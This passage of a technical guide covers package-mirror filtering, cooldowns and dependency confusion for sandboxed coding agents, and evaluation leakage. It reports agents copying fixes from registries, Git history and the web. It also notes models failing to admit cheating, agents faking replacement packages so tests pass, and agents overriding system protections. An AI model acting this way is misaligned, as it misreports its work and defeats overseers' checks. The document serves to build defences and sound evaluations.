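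Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. For his revised results, from November, he checked each package name against the live registries, using two lookup methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are similar to those of commercial models in 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, was no worse than the rest.

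All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Few attackers seem to be exploiting this yet. Within about six months, packages appeared under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages was malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

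These rates come from models that answered in one go. An agent that can search the registry may notice its mistake, but Churilov didn't test such agents. Some names that look invented also aren't errors. His earlier count of shared names included 26 that were correct in a program's `import` line but differed from the package's name. Beautiful Soup has this mismatch, since programs import `bs4` but the package is `beautifulsoup4`. Its developer has also registered `bs4` to stop anyone else from taking it.

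Checking that a package exists offers little protection, because an attacker's package exists too. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the package names these models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. A pull-through cache will fetch any of these on request. A mirror limited to approved names returns an error instead, so the agent has to look for the right package.

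### A public package in place of a private one

In a dependency confusion attack, someone publishes a package on a public registry under the name of a company's internal package. The security researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 that the company's package manager may then install the public package instead of the internal one.

The example project could suffer this attack through `page-tools`, a library it uses that isn't on PyPI. Suppose the company stores `page-tools` 1.3.1 on a private index and adds that index to pip with `extra-index-url`, while still using PyPI. pip gives neither source priority and installs the highest suitable version it finds. If an attacker publishes `page-tools` 99.0 on PyPI, a project that requires version 1.3 or later will get the attacker's package. Requiring exactly 1.3.1 doesn't fully prevent this, because the attacker can publish a 1.3.1 too. A hash in the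 lockfile would stop the substitution.

The safest way to configure pip is with a single `index-url` that points to a server holding both private and public packages, where the server never fetches private names from outside. devpi does this by default, ignoring PyPI's files for any project that exists on a private index unless an administrator makes an exception. In Artifactory, an administrator can add the private names to the exclusion patterns of the repository that fetches from PyPI.

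uv is safer than pip when it has several indexes. It searches them in order and stops at the first one that has the package, and a project can also tie a package to one index. In npm, a company can publish its private packages under a scope, a prefix such as `@example/`, and direct that scope to its own registry. Outsiders can't register names in an organisation's scope.

### How long to wait for a new version

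Neither approved names nor index settings would have stopped the axios attack, because the package was real and came from its usual source. A cooldown can stop such an attack by refusing any version that is less than *d* days old. It works if the registry removes the malicious version before it is *d* days old. The cooldown also delays urgent security fixes by *d* days unless the operator exempts them.

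In the attacks Santos-Grueiro studied, a one-day cooldown blocks 88% of the malicious releases. A longer cooldown could block at most the other five, so extending it from a day to a week would delay every fix by six more days and raise the share blocked by at most 12 percentage points. This favours a short cooldown, but the sample is small and skewed. It contains only attacks that involved stolen credentials and that somebody discovered and documented. Including malware that goes unnoticed for months would make a longer cooldown look better.

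Willison reports that the software engineer William Woodruff considers cooldowns free, easy and very effective. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, agrees only that they are easy, and doubts that they solve the problem of malicious dependencies. For instance, an attacker could write malware that does nothing suspicious until the usual waiting period is over.

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns depend on other people installing a release early and getting hacked. If everyone waited, fewer victims would raise the alarm and malware would take longer to detect. This is partly right, but security companies also find malware, and they can examine a package without running it on a customer's machine. Nesbitt (2026) describes the delay in *package managers need to cool down* as time for these companies and the community to respond.

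Waiting to serve new versions also delays security fixes, and how much that matters depends on the environment. An unpatched flaw matters little in a training sandbox that lasts an hour, but an agent in a coding product may record the old version in a lockfile that the company then uses on its own servers. An operator could exempt a version that a published security advisory names as the fix, but exempting any version its publisher calls urgent would let an attacker skip the wait.

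### Upload dates and where to enforce the wait

Most package managers can now apply a cooldown themselves. The table gives the settings that Willison (2026) lists and also covers pnpm, an alternative to npm that Santos-Grueiro studied.

| Package manager | Setting | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | `minimumReleaseAge` | Version 1.3, October 2025 |
| Deno | `--minimum-dependency-age` | Version 2.6, December 2025 |
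| uv | `exclude-newer`, with periods such as seven days | Version 0.9.17, December 2025 |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | Version 26.0, January 2026, for fixed dates; version 26.1, April 2026, for periods |
| npm | `min-release-age` | Version 11.10.0, February 2026 |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | On by default, at one day, since version 11.0.0 |

pnpm's default has an important gap. If no version is old enough, it installs a newer one anyway. A package that an attacker registered an hour ago under an invented name has no older version, so it gets through. In recent versions of pnpm, a cooldown that the user sets explicitly is strict and refuses such a package.

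These settings work only if the client can get each version's publication time. pip and uv read each file's upload time from the JSON form of the package listing. The older HTML form doesn't include it, so a mirror that offers only HTML can't support the setting. uv treats a file without an upload time as unavailable, so every installation from such a mirror will fail while the cooldown is on. npm's registry has a similar problem because its abbreviated package record omits the publication times in the full record. A mirror could also report the date it stored a file instead of the publication date, which would make old versions look new.

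An agent can turn off a client's cooldown by changing one setting, so the operator should enforce the cooldown on the mirror. This also addresses one of Paterson's complaints about cooldowns, that each package manager has to be configured separately.

The operator of a synchronised mirror can copy new files to a separate disk and release them to clients after *d* days if the public registry still lists them. This method doesn't depend on upload dates in the mirror's listings. A pull-through cache has to leave recent versions out of its listings and refuse direct requests for their files, because an agent that knows a file's address could otherwise still download it.

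### Scanners and publication records

A scanner looks for malware in a package's code or compares the package with a list of known malicious ones. A list contains only packages that somebody has already reported, so it may be of little use in an attack's first hours. It works better with a cooldown, which gives people time to report the package. Code analysis can examine a release immediately but may mistake ordinary packages for malware. For example, Prisma's script downloads a program from an outside server, as many malicious scripts do.

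Another approach is to check how a release reached the registry. Many projects publish through an automated process that leaves a signed record. An attacker with a stolen password may upload a release by hand, without that record. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks any version whose evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier version's.

Santos-Grueiro tested this policy on the latest versions of 1,000 of the most popular npm packages, and 16 of them failed to install. Fourteen of the failures came from one release, semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The policy blocked 7.6% of 997 recently updated packages.

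The policy flagged 17 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding the missing evidence. Publication records show that something changed, but not whether the maintainer approved the change. The one-day cooldown performed much better on the same attacks, but it also delays every legitimate release.

### Tests whose answers are in the registry

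None of these filters prevents an agent from downloading the answer to its test, because the answer is usually a legitimate package. Many coding evaluations ask an agent to repair a real flaw in an old version of a public library. The library's developers have already fixed the flaw, so the registry holds a later version that contains the fix. *SWE-Chain* (2026) is a benchmark that asks agents to upgrade packages from one release to the next, so the next release contains the solution to the whole task.

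The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an agent doing this when it reviewed its own evaluation logs in 2025. It had run SWE-bench Verified with an open network so that agents could install dependencies. OpenAI's o3 used this access to look up newer code on GitHub and to install, with pip, the latest version of the library it was meant to repair, whose source it then read. o3 solved 2 of 498 tasks by copying newer code, and no other model solved a task this way.

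Those models are old, and other evaluations have since found much more copying. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports an audit by Cursor of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. In 63% of one leading model's successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Agents most often found the fix in the merged change on the public web, and sometimes in the project's Git history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares the software around the model, found later changes in the Git history of its test containers and measured the effect of removing them.

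| Model and benchmark | What the evaluators closed | Fall in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model on SWE-bench Pro (Cursor's audit) | Git history and the open web | 14.1 |
| Cursor's own model on SWE-bench Pro (Cursor's audit) | Git history and the open web | 20.7 |
| A 27-billion-parameter model in 60 trials (*Arctic-SWE*) | Git history and the network | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on 300 multilingual tasks (*Claw-SWE-Bench*) | Later Git history | 8.0 |
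| Kimi 2.6 on the same tasks (*Claw-SWE-Bench*) | Later Git history | 5.0 |

Some of the fall may come from losing legitimate uses of the network, such as reading documentation. But in *Arctic-SWE*'s open environment, 19 of the 39 successful attempts contained a retrieved answer, so copying was common there.

Closing one route to a solution often sends agents to another. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training groups of cooperating agents on 147 environments. After its developers removed the Git history from one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the finished change from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Le and colleagues also conclude that blocking only Git history or only web search isn't enough, because agents can find the same fix through either.

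An agent can also obtain answers through a permitted package registry. Cursor's sealed environment still allowed package registries, so its lower scores may still include copied answers. In *Avalon-M1*, the developers had to restrict Go's public package server because it supplies unreleased code as well as finished releases. An agent can request any later change to a project by the change's identifier, or get the same code from copies of the project under other owners' names. The developers therefore block every name of the task's own library, including these copies, before they allow the rest of the Go registry.

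Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that instructions alone won't solve the problem. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, often by searching the internet for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates also include attacks on other systems and attempts to make the evaluation software reveal the answer. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't reliably admit what they had done.

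The sources disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. *Arctic-SWE* found that a smaller model exploited the open environment much less, while AISI saw no clear trend with capability and attributed the differences mainly to training. The two findings don't measure the same thing, since a weak model may try to cheat without succeeding. Evaluators have reason to close the leak either way.

CAISI responded by running its coding evaluations fully offline. Its cybersecurity evaluations still allow package installation and certain websites, because installing software was the most common use of the internet in its logs. To test offline, *Arctic-SWE* had to drop nine of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests needed the network. A package mirror wouldn't have helped, since those tests contact ordinary websites such as httpbin.org.

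Datasets can also contain answers. Scale AI, which evaluates models, found that blocking Hugging Face lowered scores by about 15%, according to NIST, CAISI's parent institute. *Avalon-M1* lets some agents download models from Hugging Face but not datasets. The same rule would let the example project download its text-classification model without giving it access to the rest of the site.

### Date cutoffs

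A date cutoff hides every package version published after a fixed date. If the evaluator sets it to the date of the code that the agent receives, the agent can install what a developer could have installed that day, but not the later library release that contains the fix. Blocking the library by name is simpler, but it can break packages that depend on it, whereas a cutoff leaves the older versions available.

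Tasks in one benchmark usually start from code of different dates, so they can't all share one cutoff date for package versions. A cutoff early enough to hide the answers to the earliest tasks would also hide versions that later tasks need. The mirror therefore has to identify which task each request comes from. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network layer that could support this. The layer attaches each sandbox's identity to its traffic and can direct package requests to selected snapshots, which are copies of a registry from a particular time.

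An evaluator can also use the cooldown settings described above to give uv or pip a fixed cutoff date. This is convenient for building an image, but for a test, the cutoff must be set on the mirror. Like a cooldown, it must apply to the files as well as the listings.

A cutoff doesn't recreate the past exactly. Versions that developers have deleted since the cutoff date are missing, and so are files that they added later to an old version, such as a wheel for a new release of Python. An installation that worked on that date may therefore fail, and the error may not mention the cutoff.

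It also applies only to what comes through the mirror. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure software, found that agents recovered the finished package from copies already inside the container, some of them in the Python environment of the software that ran the agent. pip can cause the same problem because it carries its own copy of `requests`, a library that the agent must repair in several SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a recent pip in the image may contain the repaired code.

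A cutoff also does not remove older answers. One of Le and colleagues' tasks involved a regression, a flaw that returned after the developers had fixed it. Their agent searched the Git history for the issue number and found a change that matched the solution. In such a case, an earlier release that the cutoff still allows may contain the correct code. A real developer could have consulted that release too, so the evaluator has to decide whether reading it counts as cheating.

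### Errors of each filter

The table assumes that the operator enforces each filter on the mirror.

| Filter | What it blocks wrongly | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval list of names | Useful packages that nobody foresaw | Malicious new versions of approved packages, and answers in later versions |
| Approval list of exact versions | New packages, and every update until someone approves it | Malware that the reviewer missed, and answers in approved versions |
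| Cooldown | Urgent fixes, until the wait is over or someone exempts them | Malware that stays undetected for longer than the wait, and almost all test answers |
| Scanning | Legitimate packages that resemble malware | New or well-hidden malware, and all test answers |
| Date cutoff | Later fixes and features, and files added later to old versions | Malware from before the cutoff, and answers that are older or come from elsewhere |

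For a coding product, a one-day cooldown is a sensible default because it blocks most known attacks and still lets an agent install `pypdf` mid-task. The operator should also add a rule that reserves the company's private package names. An approval list of names alone would have been a poor defence against the attacks of 2025 and 2026, since reviewers approve packages like axios.

An evaluation with a fixed set of tasks can use an approval list of exact versions, taken from lockfiles that predate each fix. This is stricter than a date cutoff because it also excludes unrelated packages that happen to contain the answer. A cutoff suits tasks in which choosing a package is part of the test. The evaluator then has to search the image for newer copies of the library and block GitHub, or the agent can get the fix without using the mirror.

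## Finding out why an installation failed

When a mirror does not offer a version, pip may print "Could not find a version that satisfies the requirement". It prints the same line for a misspelt name or a broken connection, because the message means only that pip found no suitable file. The cause is usually higher in the output, in the warnings from pip's earlier attempts.

In an example on IBM's support site, pip reports "Network is unreachable" and then fails to install `cxvpy`, a misspelling of the optimisation library `cvxpy`. IBM attributes the failure to the network and suggests a command that uses a proxy, but that command also corrects the spelling. A user who fixed the connection and reran the original command would probably have got the same final error, or a package from an unknown author if somebody had registered the misspelt name.

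### A diagnostic order

The quickest method is to check the stages in the order they happen, since a fault at one stage hides any faults in later ones.

| Stage | Typical message | Check that separates it from its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | `Name or service not known`, or `ENOTFOUND` in Node.js | Run `getent hosts` with the proxy's name, or the mirror's if there is no proxy |
| Route | `Network is unreachable`, `Connection refused` or a timeout | Run `nc -vz` with the address and port of the proxy or mirror |
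| Proxy refusal | `Tunnel connection failed: 403 Forbidden` | Look for the refused host in the proxy's log |
| Certificate | `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` | Use `curl -v` to see who issued the certificate |
| Authentication | `401 Unauthorized`, or a request for a username | Repeat the request with a password known to work |
| Missing package | `from versions: none`, or `E404` in npm | Request the package's listing and see whether the server returns a 404 error |
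| Missing version | `from versions:` and a list of other versions, or `ETARGET` in npm | Look for the version in the listing |
| Missing file for this platform | `from versions: none`, although the listing contains the version | Compare the file names with the tags from `pip debug --verbose` |
| Install script | `subprocess-exited-with-error` in pip, or `command failed` in npm | For npm, install with `--ignore-scripts` and see whether the error disappears |

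One command covers most of the first six stages:

```bash
curl -v https://packages.example.com/pypi/simple/beautifulsoup4/
```

The output from curl includes the name lookup, the connection, any response from the proxy, the certificate and the mirror's status code, followed by the listing. If curl succeeds but pip fails, they are probably using different proxy settings, certificates or addresses.

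Changing settings without such checks can take a long time and achieve nothing. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, describes a failed attempt to set up Prometheus, a monitoring program written in Go. The agent alternated between changing proxy and checksum settings, lengthening timeouts and clearing cache locks, and many of its attempts ended in a timeout or a failed download. It needed evidence that each change had affected the build.

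### Failures before the request reaches the mirror

Behind an egress proxy, some network checks can fail even when installations work. The proxy looks up outside names, so `getent hosts pypi.org` may fail in the sandbox. `ping` is also a poor test. In *Codex: ping: connect: Network is unreachable*, a single report on OpenAI's forum, a user who had turned on permissive network access still couldn't ping google.com. A reply suggested trying curl instead, because ping doesn't use HTTP.

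pip's proxy errors need careful reading because they begin with "Cannot connect to proxy" even when pip has reached the proxy and the proxy has refused the request. The second half of the message gives the reason. In an old forum case, *I can't install letsencrypt*, it was "Name or service not known", so the proxy's own name was the problem. If it is "403 Forbidden", the proxy is working and the host is probably not on the allowlist.

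The type of error can also show whether a program used the proxy at all. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested agents behind an allowlist of 205 domains. A request for any other domain through their proxy got a 403 error, while a direct connection failed with "connection refused". Other firewalls drop packets without replying, so the program waits until it times out. The network layer described in *Beam Model Technical Report* can either reject connections or drop them. Rejecting them makes diagnosis much faster, and dropping them adds little protection against an agent that already knows it is in a restricted environment.

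Programs that ignore the proxy are a common cause of confusing errors. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex internet access not working*, a user's tests couldn't reach an outside service and failed with `ENETUNREACH`, Node.js's code for an unreachable network. A reply explained that Node's `fetch` function has to be configured to use the proxy in `HTTP_PROXY`. npm reads the proxy variables itself, so packages may install normally before the project's own JavaScript fails. Recent versions of Node.js also read them if `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` is set to 1.

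A second user in the thread had the same error, but the same explanation doesn't fit. They had allowed api.openai.com, and its name resolved correctly. `nc` failed, which proved little because it ignores the proxy variables, but curl reads them and also failed. Giving Node the proxy's address didn't help either. The user suspected a fault in Codex, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. These two cases don't show how common either problem is.

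The proxy variables may also be missing. Red Hat's *Unable to install packages using pip through proxy* describes a failed pip installation of Beautiful Soup with the error "Address family not supported by protocol". Despite the wording, this happens because the network requires a proxy and the environment has no proxy settings.

The proxy's log is better evidence than a confusing error message from the client. In the forum post *python 3 pip cannot reach pypi through squid proxy*, a user got "Network is unreachable" from pip, but Squid's log showed `TCP_TUNNEL/200`, meaning that Squid had connected to PyPI, followed by an aborted tunnel. This rules out an allowlist refusal, so adding PyPI to the list again would not have helped.

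Some products report the refusal directly. GitHub adds a warning to the agent's pull request or comment that lists the blocked address and the command that requested it. Superconductor's *Network sandboxing* describes a similar warning in the chat window of its platform for running coding agents.

Certificate errors usually mean that the program doesn't trust the certificate authority of a decrypting proxy. If curl works but another program doesn't, that program probably keeps its own list of trusted authorities. The issuer's name helps to show whether the certificate came from the proxy or from a private server with its own authority.

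A 403 error can also come from the registry, when a password is valid but doesn't permit the download. The response headers or the proxy's log will normally show which server sent the error. For private packages, npm's registry may return a 404 error to a user without permission, so the credentials are worth checking before concluding that the package doesn't exist.

### Failures after the mirror responds

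Once the listing loads, pip's list of versions can help explain the failure. FixDevs, an unsigned troubleshooting blog, gives the example of a request for version 2.3.0 that fails with "from versions: 1.0.0, 1.1.0, 2.0.0, 2.1.0". The server has the package, but either it doesn't have version 2.3.0 or pip can't use that version.

An empty list, which pip prints as "from versions: none", is harder to interpret. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs computing clusters for researchers, tells users to check the package's name and version first. It also warns that its systems discard wheels labelled `manylinux_x_y`, a common format for compiled Linux packages, so pip may print an empty list for a package with dozens of releases. Similar problems occur on Alpine Linux, which can't use manylinux wheels, and with Python versions for which the package's developers have published no wheel.

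A correctly configured mirror may not have the file yet. Nightingale's *Error: Unable to pip install packages* describes this problem on a health-research platform without internet access, where the internal devpi cache doesn't respond to pip until it has fetched the package. If the download is large, pip can time out first and print "from versions: none". The correct fix is then to wait and run the command again. This would not help with a version hidden by a cooldown of several days or by a date cutoff.

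To distinguish these causes, the operator can use a machine outside the sandbox to compare the mirror's listing with the public registry's. If the public registry has the version and the mirror doesn't, the mirror's filter settings and the time of its last refresh should explain the difference. An operator who filters packages could save users this work by publishing the filter rules, since pip can't distinguish a withheld version from one that never existed.

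### Diagnosing the example project

Suppose the example project runs in an environment whose only permitted host is packages.example.com, a mirror of PyPI and npm. Beautiful Soup installs, and the mirror's log contains all of pip's requests.

npm downloads Prisma's package from the mirror, but the install script fails to reach binaries.prisma.sh. With `--ignore-scripts` the command succeeds, which confirms that the registry part is working, though Prisma still lacks its compiled file.

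In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, one user had a similar problem with `onnxruntime-node`, a library for running machine-learning models. Installation still failed even after the user moved it to the setup script, which had internet access. According to a later post, the dependencies installed without trouble in the container image OpenAI publishes as a close match for Codex's. An install script that ignored Codex's proxy would produce this pattern, but the thread doesn't include the error, so this is a guess. Another user recommended leaving the setup script empty and asking the agent to run the install command with internet access, because this gives much fuller output. This is a reasonable test in a throwaway environment with no secrets.

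When pip tries to install `page-tools`, it runs Git, and Git's error message includes github.com. The mirror's log contains no request for the library, as it would if the mirror had been asked for a package it lacked. The fix must therefore include changing the Git address in the requirements file.

The missing model file causes an error when the program first loads the model, not during installation. The error message mentions huggingface.co, and a PyPI mirror does not host such files.

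### Hidden hosts and missing system software

Prisma is one of many packages that need a host besides the registry. The package manager can also be a hidden dependency. In the first post of the pnpm thread, the failed request was for pnpm 9.3.0, not for one of the project's packages. Corepack, a tool that downloads the package manager version a project specifies, had to fetch pnpm before the installation could start. Corepack has its own registry setting, `COREPACK_NPM_REGISTRY`, so an operator who has configured only npm may still see this error.

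If a listing loads but the download fails, the listing probably points to a different host, as PyPI's does. A redirect can cause the same failure, and it is harder to notice because the original address looks correct. Running `curl -IL` with the file's address prints each redirect. For the example project's model, this would show the storage hosts behind huggingface.co.

PyTorch publishes some builds on a separate index, including builds for particular GPUs and a smaller CPU-only build. Their versions often have a suffix, as in `2.9.0+cpu`. Requesting that version from a PyPI mirror fails with an error whose list of available versions includes `2.9.0` but not `2.9.0+cpu`. The second index is worth mirroring only if the task needs that build.

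Missing system software can look like a Python problem. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) reports that `ModuleNotFoundError` may come from a missing Python package or a missing system library, which need completely different repairs. Error messages from failed builds often name a compiler or header file that only apt can supply. An ordinary user can't normally install apt packages, so a permission error may remain after the operator has opened the network.

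A firewall that filters by IP address can also make installations fail on some days and not others. *Agent runtime installs*, an internal audit of a two-agent system, examined a plan to allow traffic by IP address alone and block npm. It concluded that the plan would break every task on a project with a `package.json` file, because such projects need `npm install`. Adding npm's addresses to the rules wouldn't help for long, because its hosting network has about 1,500 address ranges, and they change. The audit predicted this from the design before anyone applied the policy, but the reasoning is sound.

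The audit recommends rules based on host names instead, but a wildcard in Google's version covers only one level, so `*.nuget.org` matches api.nuget.org but not foo.bar.nuget.org. The audit also found that the agents were instructed to install tools with `sudo apt-get install`, which a separate guard already blocked, so no network change would have fixed that problem.

### How often dependencies are the problem

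Several recent benchmarks test whether agents can turn a repository into a working installation. Their results give some idea of how often dependencies cause failure, although their definitions of success differ.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine programming languages. For each issue, the agent had to build a Docker environment and write a test that failed on the original code and passed after the known fix. The best model succeeded in 37.7% of attempts. On average, 36.1% of attempts failed because the Docker image didn't build, which is about half of all failures. Only 2.6% of attempts failed because a dependency was missing from a finished image. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably succeed more often.

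Zhou and colleagues tested installation on 100 Python repositories. Their own system, which reuses repairs from earlier projects, succeeded on 92%, compared with 73% for Claude Code running the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Incompatible versions contributed to 22% of Claude Code's failures and an invalid or incomplete installation to 37%, and some failures involved both. The researchers also designed the system that judged which installations worked, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

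*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) required agents to install software from 51 research papers on new virtual machines and run one experiment from each paper. The success rates of five models ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete, often after running an easier test than the task required.

| Study | Success means | Success rate | Failures linked to dependencies |
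|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A new test fails before the fix and passes after it | 17.2–37.7% | Failed image builds, about 52% of failures |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tests and documented commands run without setup errors | 73% for Claude Code, 92% for SetupX | Incomplete installations in 37% of Claude Code's failures and 63% of SetupX's |
| Wang and colleagues | An experiment from the paper runs | 7.8–51.0% | No separate figure for dependencies, but 56% of failures were early stops |

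A looser definition of success gives much higher scores. Zhou and colleagues found that 90% of repositories passed an existing benchmark's check for missing imports, which reads the code without running it, but only 38% passed when the researchers imported the dependencies. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) found a similar gap in AI research code. Agents matched the graphics software correctly in 79.5–93.2% of cases, but the program then ran on a single processor in only 41.9–48.8%. Someone testing a repair should therefore run the program, because a successful install command is weak evidence that the program works.

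None of these studies compares an open network with a restricted one, so their dependency failures can't be attributed to a firewall, though the network can still matter. *daVinci-Env* (2026), which describes a system that builds coding environments in bulk, reports that timeouts while downloading dependencies were the most common cause of failed builds. The system used prebuilt base images to avoid them. However, a timeout on an unreliable connection is a different problem from a host that the network blocks.

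Davidovich and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of the restriction itself. They ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks under three policies. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy, the success rate was 72.5% with full access, 66.9% without administrator rights, and 65.1% after the researchers also limited the network, the writable files and the remaining privileges. These last limits, only one of which was on the network, together lowered the success rate by just 1.8 percentage points.

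This is encouraging for a broad allowlist, but it doesn't show that a mirror alone would be enough. The permitted domains included the main registries, GitHub and large storage services. The official solutions to 36 tasks needed outside hosts, and 21 of the 30 domains involved weren't on the list. The network alone made only one task impossible, because the others could get the same or equivalent files from permitted hosts. For example, R packages were available from conda-forge when CRAN, the main R registry, was blocked.

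### Choosing a repair

Correcting proxy settings or a certificate list doesn't give the environment any access that the operator hadn't already approved. Fixing a missing host or file requires a decision about how much access to add, because the easiest fix is often the one that adds the most.

Adding a host gives the agent access to everything the host offers for as long as the rule lasts. To limit this access, Superconductor lets a rule created from a blocked request cover one path instead of the whole domain, and one ticket instead of the whole project. Rules that users write themselves give read-only access by default. A one-off download justifies a path rule for one ticket, while a private registry the team uses every day may justify a project rule.

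Copying a file to the mirror makes it available to every environment that uses the mirror, without letting the sandbox connect to any new destination. If an operator uploads the file, the mirror's own connections stay the same, but if the operator instead adds another public source to a pull-through cache, agents can make the cache contact that source too. Building the file into an image affects only containers started from that image, but someone has to rebuild the image when the file's version changes.

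*VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix vulnerable dependencies, used two of these repairs when installations needed GitHub. It blocked GitHub because the eventual fixes were there, but Gradle's launcher needed the site to download Gradle. *VulnBump* kept the block and put the required Gradle files in the environment beforehand. For two repositories whose setup also fetched from GitHub, it lifted the host block and kept only the rules on Claude Code's web-fetching tool, so an agent could have reached GitHub from the shell in those two tasks. Preparing the files in advance takes more work but is clearly the better repair for a test.

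The table compares the options for failures in and around the example project.

| Missing item | Add a host | Copy to the mirror | Build into the image | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma's compiled file | Opens Prisma's download server | Adds one file, which Prisma can find through its `PRISMA_ENGINES_MIRROR` setting | Adds one file, which must match the installed version | Prisma doesn't work |
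| `page-tools` | Opens GitHub, unless the proxy can limit access to one repository | Adds one wheel | Adds one wheel | The project lacks a required library |
| The model file | Opens other models and datasets, plus the storage hosts | Requires a general file server and adds one file | Adds one large file | The project can't sort its pages |
| A special PyTorch build | Opens a second package index | Adds the chosen wheels for every sandbox | Adds the build to one image | The agent uses the ordinary build |
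| A system library | Opens an apt source, and installation usually needs administrator rights | Requires an apt mirror and the same rights | Adds the library and gives the agent no new rights | Packages that need the library fail |
| A withheld version | Opens the public registry and defeats the filter | Makes an exception for every sandbox | Makes an exception for one image | The agent uses an older version or waits |

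For this project, the best choice is to put `page-tools` on the mirror and build the model into the image. Prisma's file could go in either place. A developer with an ordinary coding product might prefer to allow binaries.prisma.sh, since that host serves a narrow purpose and the file changes with Prisma's version.

Refusal is right when the missing item would give the agent something the restriction is meant to withhold. Davidovich and colleagues didn't add Hugging Face to their allowlist for the one task that their network rule made impossible, because that would have fitted the list to the test. Refusal doesn't keep a file out if a permitted host has a copy. In a different task, the researchers got a blocked Hugging Face model from an old Amazon storage address, which the entry `*.amazonaws.com` allowed. An evaluator who wants to keep a file out therefore has to look for copies on permitted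 hosts as well as block the file's usual address.

Some packages are unavailable for reasons that an agent has no authority to change. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes four test projects built around this problem. One package needed a password, another was on a company's internal network, a third came only through a vendor's own channel, and the fourth was on a server with an untrusted certificate. The agents usually wrote a fake replacement, which made the tests pass. They should have reported that the environment couldn't be set up, so that a person could decide whether to supply the password, trust the certificate or leave the package out.

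After any repair, the operator should repeat the installation in a new container, because files left over from earlier attempts can hide a missing host. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) describes a system that accepts an environment only after replaying its build script in a new container. In the final evaluation, only one of its Docker builds failed, compared with 22 for Claude Code and 33 for Repo2Run, another setup agent. A program can still fail after a clean build if a service it needs, such as a database, isn't running. In environments that passed the replay check, 55.6% of the remaining test errors were of a kind that usually had this cause.

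## Preparing for what agents do when access is blocked

By the time a person looks into a failed installation, the agent has usually reacted to it. An agent that can't download the PDF library `pypdf`, as in the earlier example, might respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the agent does about `pypdf` | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and reporting | Tells the user which package it needs | Giving up on a task it could have finished |
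| Retrying | Runs pip again with other options or addresses | Wasted time and money |
| Substituting | Uses another PDF library | An unsuitable or malicious substitute |
| Rewriting | Writes its own PDF reader | Bugs, and more code to maintain |
| Faking | Writes a stand-in that returns invented text | Tests pass but the program doesn't work |
| Probing | Looks for a flaw in the proxy or the mirror | An attack on systems outside the sandbox |

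*Network Policy*, a Collabnix workshop exercise on Docker's sandboxes, gives a small example of an agent retrying. The user blocks pypi.org and asks the agent to install `requests`. The first attempt fails because the system's Python is set up to prevent changes to its packages, which is unrelated to the network. The agent overrides this protection with `--break-system-packages`, but pip finds no matching distribution. The agent then requests the package's page with curl and gets a 403 error.

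Collabnix's conclusion that a smarter agent can't bypass a network rule holds for a direct connection to pypi.org, but a smarter agent may find a flaw in a service that the rules still permit. OpenAI's agents did this with their package mirror in July 2026.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how persistent agents are when they get no warning of their environment's limits and see only ordinary error messages. Under the strictest policy, 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records included a network refusal, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals. Runs in which the system denied administrator rights averaged only 1.4 such denials, perhaps because trying another host might work, while asking again for the same rights rarely does.

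The agents seldom gave up quickly. On solvable tasks, early stops rose only from 2.4% of runs with full access to 2.7% under the strictest policy. About 59% of the extra failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. But the researchers classified failures by running time, so a run in which an agent worked for an hour and then honestly reported a missing package would count as a wrong solution.

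Workarounds can be expensive even when they succeed. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, each 100 times with restrictions and 100 times without. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and they attribute 97% of the increase to workarounds such as rebuilding tools from source or finding substitute data. The success rate held at 84% for building a C compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier.

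Another task asked for the number of tokens in a Hugging Face dataset that the network rules made unavailable. In one run, the agent's request failed and the agent never obtained the data, but it submitted the expected number, 79586, and passed. In all, 13 runs passed by submitting that number. The model may have seen the answer during training, though the transcript doesn't show whether it did. The scoring program checked only for the number, so it couldn't distinguish a memorised or invented answer from a calculated one.

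### Unsolved tasks and the message board

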